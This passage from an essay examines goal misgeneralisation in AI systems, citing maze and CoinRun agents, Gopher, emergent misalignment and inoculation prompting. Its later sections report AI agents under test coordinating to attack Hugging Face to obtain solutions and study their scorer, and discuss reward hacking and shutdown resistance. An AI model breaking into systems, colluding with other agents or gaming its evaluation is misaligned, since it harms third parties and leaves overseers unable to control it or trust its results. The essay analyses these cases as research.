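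In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but neither kind did better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifiers' biases could explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not directly encode goals.

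This conclusion is much too broad for the experiment. The classifier received the raw weights, which can look very different in networks that do the same thing. For example, we can arrange the ten units of a hidden layer in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. The studies of mazes, Sokoban and GPT-OSS-20B instead examined the network's activations during a task.

An easier way to find out what one of these small networks has learned is to give it points from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. If it succeeds on only one task, there is a fact about which task it learned, even if no classifier can extract that fact from the weights. Sorting points also involves no steps towards an end, so these networks have "goals" only in the very broad sense in which an image classifier does. The experiment is a good reason not to expect the same goal to produce the same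 pattern in the weights of every network, but it provides little evidence about whether we can find a goal in the activations of one network.

### Goals that combine

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives a stricter account of goals, describing them as representations that combine with one another and with knowledge about the world. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury will train, but increase the distance gradually. If she learns that stretching helps prevent injuries, she will start to stretch, whereas a habit would not adjust in this way.

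Psychologists use this difference to test animals. A rat learns to run to a particular place in a maze for water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal and not just following a habit.

The lift fails this stricter test. If the restaurant moves from the seventh floor to the eighth, the stored 7 will still take visitors to the seventh. The Sokoban network does better, because it combines the positions of the targets with the walls of an unfamiliar level. The CoinRun agent's network has no memory of earlier moves, so it can't learn during a run that the end wall no longer brings reward. To give it the rat's test, researchers would have to train it a little further on levels where the wall brings no reward. If it needed thousands of these levels to stop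 running to the wall, "habit" would be a better description than "goal".

Abel and Ho also point out that combining two goals differs from combining two behaviours. Suppose a rat takes one route to a big piece of cheese via a small blue piece, and another via a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would find a route that collects all three.

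This suggests a further test for the maze network. Turner reports that his top-right vector can be combined, to a limited but substantial extent, with a "cheese vector" that affects whether the network ignores the cheese. If the two vectors represent goals, strengthening both should make the agent fetch the cheese on its way to the corner where the maze allows. If they only push the agent in two directions, it might end up somewhere between the cheese and the corner.

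### Flies and small dark things

If researchers found a state in the CoinRun network that steered the agent to the end of every training level, they would still have to work out whether it represented the coin, the right-hand end, or only a coin at the right-hand end. The state would be ambiguous in the same way as the training data.

Philosophers have a similar dispute over whether Fodor's frog snaps at flies or at anything small and dark. Cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and when they respond, the frog snaps. Usually it catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the cells' signal means "fly", but if the signal means "small dark thing", the frog is right about what is there and only unlucky that it isn't food.

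Ruth Millikan argues that the signal means food, because food has to be there for the snap to benefit the frog. Karen Neander argues that the signal means something small, dark and moving, because the cells have the function of detecting those features.

These views can lead to different diagnoses of CoinRun. Suppose the state is active at a wall with no coin, and the agent runs there. On a view like Millikan's, the state might mean "coin", because the behaviour was rewarded in training only when it led to a coin. The agent would then have the right goal but be mistaken about where the coin is, which sounds like a failure of capability. On a view like Neander's, the state would mean "wall", and the agent would have the wrong goal. Millikan's view would also reclassify many apparent cases of goal misgeneralisation as mistakes of perception, since a state shaped by training would tend to mean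 whatever training rewarded.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may depend partly on the environment. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They also mention an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star, who is travelling to Venus whether she knows it or not. If they are right, even a complete description of a network's internals might not determine its goal.

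But experiments can still tell us a good deal about such a state, since we can separate the coin from the wall and record when the state is active:

| Active at a coin away from the wall? | Active at a wall without a coin? | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Coin |
| No | Yes | Wall |
| No | No | Coin and wall together |
| Yes | Yes | Coin or wall |

These readings are no more precise than the tests. A state that is active at every coin we try might represent coins or round yellow things. Goals inferred from behaviour have the same problem of detail. Abel and Ho suggest that a goal represents a ranking of policies, so two representations have the same meaning if they rank policies alike. "Get the coin" and "get to the wall" give the same ranking in the training levels but not over a wider set of levels, so we have to decide which levels count before we can say whether the two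 goals differ.

Philosophers can accept all the results of such experiments and still disagree about what the state represents. But what the rest of the network detects can make some of their answers much less plausible. The maze network detects cheese in places where cheese never appeared in training, and it sometimes goes to the empty corner anyway, so it would be strange to say that it has mistaken the corner for cheese.

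## Whether the definition works for language models

A language model can read a description of its task, whereas the maze agent had only images and rewards as information about what its designers wanted. The description often makes the intended goal easier to identify, but other parts of the definition become harder to apply.

Developers state their aims in words, such as being helpful and harmless, and those words can cover situations absent from training. Training feedback often comes from people who rate answers or from a program that grades them. Raters can disagree or make mistakes, whereas CoinRun always gave 10 points for a coin. One model also takes on different goals in different prompts. It may try to win at chess in one conversation and lose on purpose to a child in the next, so we have to specify the prompt when we ask what its goal is.

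Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it ascribes a goal to a model only in a particular setting. Each case below requires checking whether the training feedback was correct, what the designers intended, whether the model is still capable of it, and whether the model's behaviour fits some other goal instead.

### "What's 6?"

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each one, a computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns in an expression, such as $x+y-3$, and then evaluated it. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It did well with one and with three. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The user replied "6", and Gopher answered 8.

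The "training" here consists of the ten dialogues, since the experiment left Gopher's parameters unchanged. All ten were correct examples, and Gopher could clearly add 6 and 2. The intended goal was to evaluate the expression with as few questions as possible, but Gopher's behaviour fitted a different goal, asking at least one question before answering. The dialogues were also compatible with "ask exactly two questions", but the tests with one and three unknowns rule that out as Gopher's goal.

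This meets every part of the definition. The complaint that the model merely continued a pattern in one of the ways the data allowed is weaker here than for CoinRun, because the prompt stated the intended goal. The ten dialogues left open what to do when there are no unknowns, but the prompt also told Gopher to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables, and that instruction covers 6 + 2.

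Asking a question may not be much of a goal. Treating it as one predicts what Gopher will do with 9 − 4, but the researchers didn't test whether Gopher would look for another way to ask if the user refused to answer. A habit of starting with a question would explain the results equally well.

### Advice for a shoplifter

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training a language model on people's preferences between answers, aiming to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. GPT-3, which had not had this training, responded to the same question with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. The training had apparently taught InstructGPT to answer questions without teaching it which ones to refuse.

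Shah and colleagues suggest that the training questions were mostly innocuous. For such questions, the goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm" lead to the same reply. If they are right, InstructGPT may have learned the first goal although its designers intended the second.

However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Raters who saw a question about theft may therefore have preferred the answer that gave advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were noisy, with only some raters preferring the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

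Whether the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on whether the feedback was correct, and there may be no fact about that. OpenAI's records could show which answers raters preferred if they compared answers to questions about theft, but there are no ratings to check if no such question came up.

Disagreement among raters creates a further problem. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the advice and 45 prefer a refusal. A scoring model trained to predict their choices will score the advice slightly higher, so training would push the language model towards giving it, even though almost half the ratings were correct by the standard of harmlessness. It makes sense to call this misspecification, because more training on the same ratings would make the behaviour worse.

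### Insecure code and recorder solos

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations too. For example, it becomes more likely to promote anti-human views. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Inoculation Prompting*.

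Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with three sets of training examples. One contained insecure code, and another contained *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They made the third themselves from unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. For instance, the assistant names out-of-tune recorder solos when asked what music it likes. Each set had a closely matched control, such as popular tastes, and fine-tuning on the controls did not cause emergent misalignment.

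Whether the feedback was correct depends on what the developers wanted. For a company that wants a trustworthy programmer, insecure code is misspecified training data. But a security firm might want a model that writes flawed code for trainees to repair. For that firm the examples are correct, and only the hostile answers to other questions are a failure. The reward-hacking examples are likewise wrong for anyone who wants honest work, but they don't cover how the model should answer questions about humanity. The spread of bad behaviour to such questions is therefore a second fault, in addition to the misspecification.

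The recorder solo examples are the best candidate for goal misgeneralisation because they are harmless. Someone who wanted a chatbot with eccentric tastes could approve of every example and still be appalled by the anti-human answers that result. The examples include no scores for such answers, but they would be wrong by the developers' stated aims.

The models probably remain capable of answering well. Tan and colleagues trained one model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so training on insecure code had not removed its ability to give aligned ones.

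It is harder to say what other goal the behaviour fits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across the questions used to measure it. A model that is hostile in some answers and kind in others isn't very good at harming people, or even at sounding evil. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, reached the end of most levels. We could invent a goal that matches the uneven pattern exactly, but we could do the same for any model. These experiments are good evidence that the models generalised badly, but much weaker evidence that they acquired a particular wrong goal.

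Zhang and colleagues could partly predict this unevenness from a model's internal activations alone. Its activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. How a model generalises therefore seems to depend on its state before fine-tuning as well as on the new examples. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

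### The same answers with a different instruction

Changing the instructions in the training examples can make a large difference even if the answers stay the same, as Tan and colleagues showed with GPT-4.1. They rewrote the answers to a set of short maths questions in capitalised Spanish. After fine-tuning on these, the model used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. The two traits always occurred together in training, like the coin and the end wall.

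The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, and removed it for testing. The model now answered ordinary questions in English, but often still in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but not in capitals. They call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

The method also works when no training example shows both traits. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added an instruction about Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably used French.

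The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and tested the models without it. The models still showed the narrow trait, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

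Their explanation is that the instruction already makes the model more likely to give these answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In this kind of fine-tuning, the penalty for an answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model normally gives an insecure answer a probability of 1%, for a penalty of 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.69, and training can reduce it with a smaller change.

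In another experiment, researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This supports the explanation that inoculation works by making the answers less surprising, since the names would not have done that before the model learned the associations.

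Inoculation is relevant to the definition because it shows that training on insecure code doesn't have to make a model broadly misaligned. The model can write insecure code and still behave well on other tasks, so the training data are compatible with both narrow and broad misalignment.

We can't judge whether feedback is correct by looking only at the answers. Insecure code is a bad answer to a customer who wants a secure website, but a good answer to a teacher who wants an example of a common mistake. Betley and colleagues found that presenting insecure code as educational reduces emergent misalignment, which Tan and colleagues later interpreted as a kind of inoculation. An instruction to be evil makes the feedback correct only if the developer wants the model to obey such instructions rather than refuse them.

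Inoculation doesn't necessarily remove the tendency towards broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment. That instruction had not appeared in training and doesn't mention other bad behaviour, and they can't explain why it had this effect.

### Whether a persona is a goal

One possible explanation of emergent misalignment involves *personas*, the characters a model can present to users. Developers usually train a model to present itself as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples imply malicious intent, which shifts the model away from that persona in general. This would explain why training on insecure code affects conversations about other subjects, since someone who sabotages code is also likely to be unpleasant in other ways. It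 is less obvious why training on examples that express a taste for out-of-tune recorders would have the same effect.

A persona need not involve any goal. Alice's capital letters are part of her persona, but they serve no purpose. Other personas help us predict what a character will try to achieve. If we know someone is playing a miser, we can expect him to haggle over a taxi fare and take the sugar packets from a café, even if we have never seen him do either. On Dennett's account, a persona that predicts purposeful behaviour this well would involve goals.

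A malicious persona should therefore count as goal misgeneralisation when it leads the model to competently pursue a harmful outcome. Answers to isolated questions hardly test this. The blocked-route test would be more informative. It would give the model a task with many steps and block the easiest way to cause harm.

The persona a language model adopts may explain its behaviour more usefully than any single goal. A model playing a malicious assistant might flatter one user, insult another and sabotage a third user's code. One added sentence in the training examples may prevent all three behaviours, which suggests that they share a cause, even though we could list them as three different wrong goals.

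### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Attributing a goal became a practical problem after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's description of OpenAI's early account, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

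Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the *scorer*, the program that would mark their work, rather than to steal answers.

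Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The investigators had an AI model read the agents' written reasoning and label their apparent motives, with several labels allowed per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
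| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures alone don't support the conclusion very strongly. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common motives, because 97 had one and 89 had the other. The AI model also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. But Wijk and colleagues say that these two were often hard to distinguish, since an agent could want the records for reasons other than finding a solution. They did not have time to check the labels closely.

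The agents' behaviour after they had the answers is a better reason to believe the conclusion. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra points out that they kept coordinating after that and turned their attention to the scorer. They believed it would check the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. OpenAI made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Expecting a strict scorer gave them a reason to continue if they wanted to pass, but not if they only wanted the answer.

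The investigators give other reasons for caution. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were too long to read in full. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95% or so ran on an internal OpenAI model, which the investigators could not run experiments on. Many agents also had no clear plan for how attacking Hugging Face would help, and were just looking for something useful.

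Researchers could have separated the motives experimentally by telling the agents, truthfully, that nobody would check how they got their answers. Agents whose goal was to pass should then have submitted their answers and stopped, while any that were interested in the scorer for its own sake should have carried on.

Even "wants to pass" doesn't fit all the agents' behaviour. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail but might help the others. One agreed while it still had plenty of its budget left, after reasoning that its own chance of success might already be close to zero.

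None of these motives fits the intended goal, so whether this was goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on which was the main one. Each agent had instructions to attack a particular program using a particular flaw, and not to use other methods. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended. The main motive does matter for prevention, because removing answers from the internet would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to learn about the scorer.

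Whether an agent meets the capability condition depends on how we describe the intended goal. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to attack with the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these programs. If the intended goal was to complete the task as instructed, agents with an impossible program were incapable of it. But OpenAI presumably also wanted agents to stay within the rules when a task was impossible. They could have done that by stopping, and at least one agent did recognise the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

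We don't know whether the training feedback was correct. The behaviour would be a result of misspecification if training had rewarded agents for fooling scorers, but a good candidate for goal misgeneralisation if it had rewarded only legitimate work. The investigation's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to look at both the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Classifying a case like this one requires knowing the latter.

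### Chimpanzees and actors

A year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had warned against reading too much into this kind of behaviour. They compare attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s with research on whether AI systems scheme against people. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which people took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly repeated requests for an orange.

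Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models as "pretending" or "willing" to do things when simpler explanations are available. Researchers may give a model two conflicting instructions, for example to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down, and then report that it resists shutdown. But a model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also mentioned that another was better, and nobody would take that as evidence of scheming.

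The Hugging Face investigation avoids some of these faults. It counted motives across many agents, and nobody had written a scenario in which attacking Hugging Face was the obvious next step. But the test asked the agents to hack something, and a quarter of the 100 agents appeared to be acting partly on assignments from other agents. Instruction-following is therefore a serious alternative explanation for what some of them did, although those assignments conflicted with their original instructions.

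The investigation also lacked a useful control group, such as agents that exchanged messages but never joined the attack. If the same AI model also found an interest in the scorer about 97% of the time among those agents, that interest would not explain why the others joined. Summerfield and colleagues add that researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. This dispute weakens the figures in the table more than it weakens the observation that agents kept working when they already had the answers.

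Their most general argument is that a language model has no single character, but can play many. A good actor can improvise convincingly as a gangster, but we can't infer from this whether he would hurt anyone offstage. Similarly, a model's behaviour in one scenario may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

The possibility that a model is playing a character is a good reason not to generalise from one prompt to all the others, but it does not show that the model has no goal in the scenario itself. An actor who robs a real bank while in character still takes the money, and the police can best predict what he will do next by asking what his character wants. Shah and colleagues' definition needs only a goal within the scenario. They say that a system has no unique goal, because goals as they define them depend on the environment.

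On an interpretationist view like Dennett's, a system has the desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. A claim about what a language model wants is therefore ambiguous until we say whether it concerns the model's behaviour in one run or across all its runs. A desire to pass the test might best explain a single run of ExploitGym, while a desire to do whatever each user asks might best explain the same model's conversations with millions of users. These desires are compatible, just as a barrister may want her current client to go free and also want to do a good job for whoever hires her.

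Some philosophers require more than a good interpretation of a system's behaviour before they attribute goals to it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act to assess whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. The Hugging Face investigation provides evidence only about dispositions, since the investigators had transcripts but no access to the main model.

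Even the transcripts need careful interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, transmit information without creating new content. In response to the objection that models produce new sentences, they argue that these sentences can inherit their meaning from text people wrote, although they think the view faces a separate challenge. If they are right about inherited meaning, an agent's statement that it wants to help its peers could be meaningful without expressing a desire. Giving up its own chance of success to help them is better evidence that it has that goal. Researchers could test this by varying how much helping would reduce the agent's chance of success and who would benefit, then seeing whether it still volunteered.
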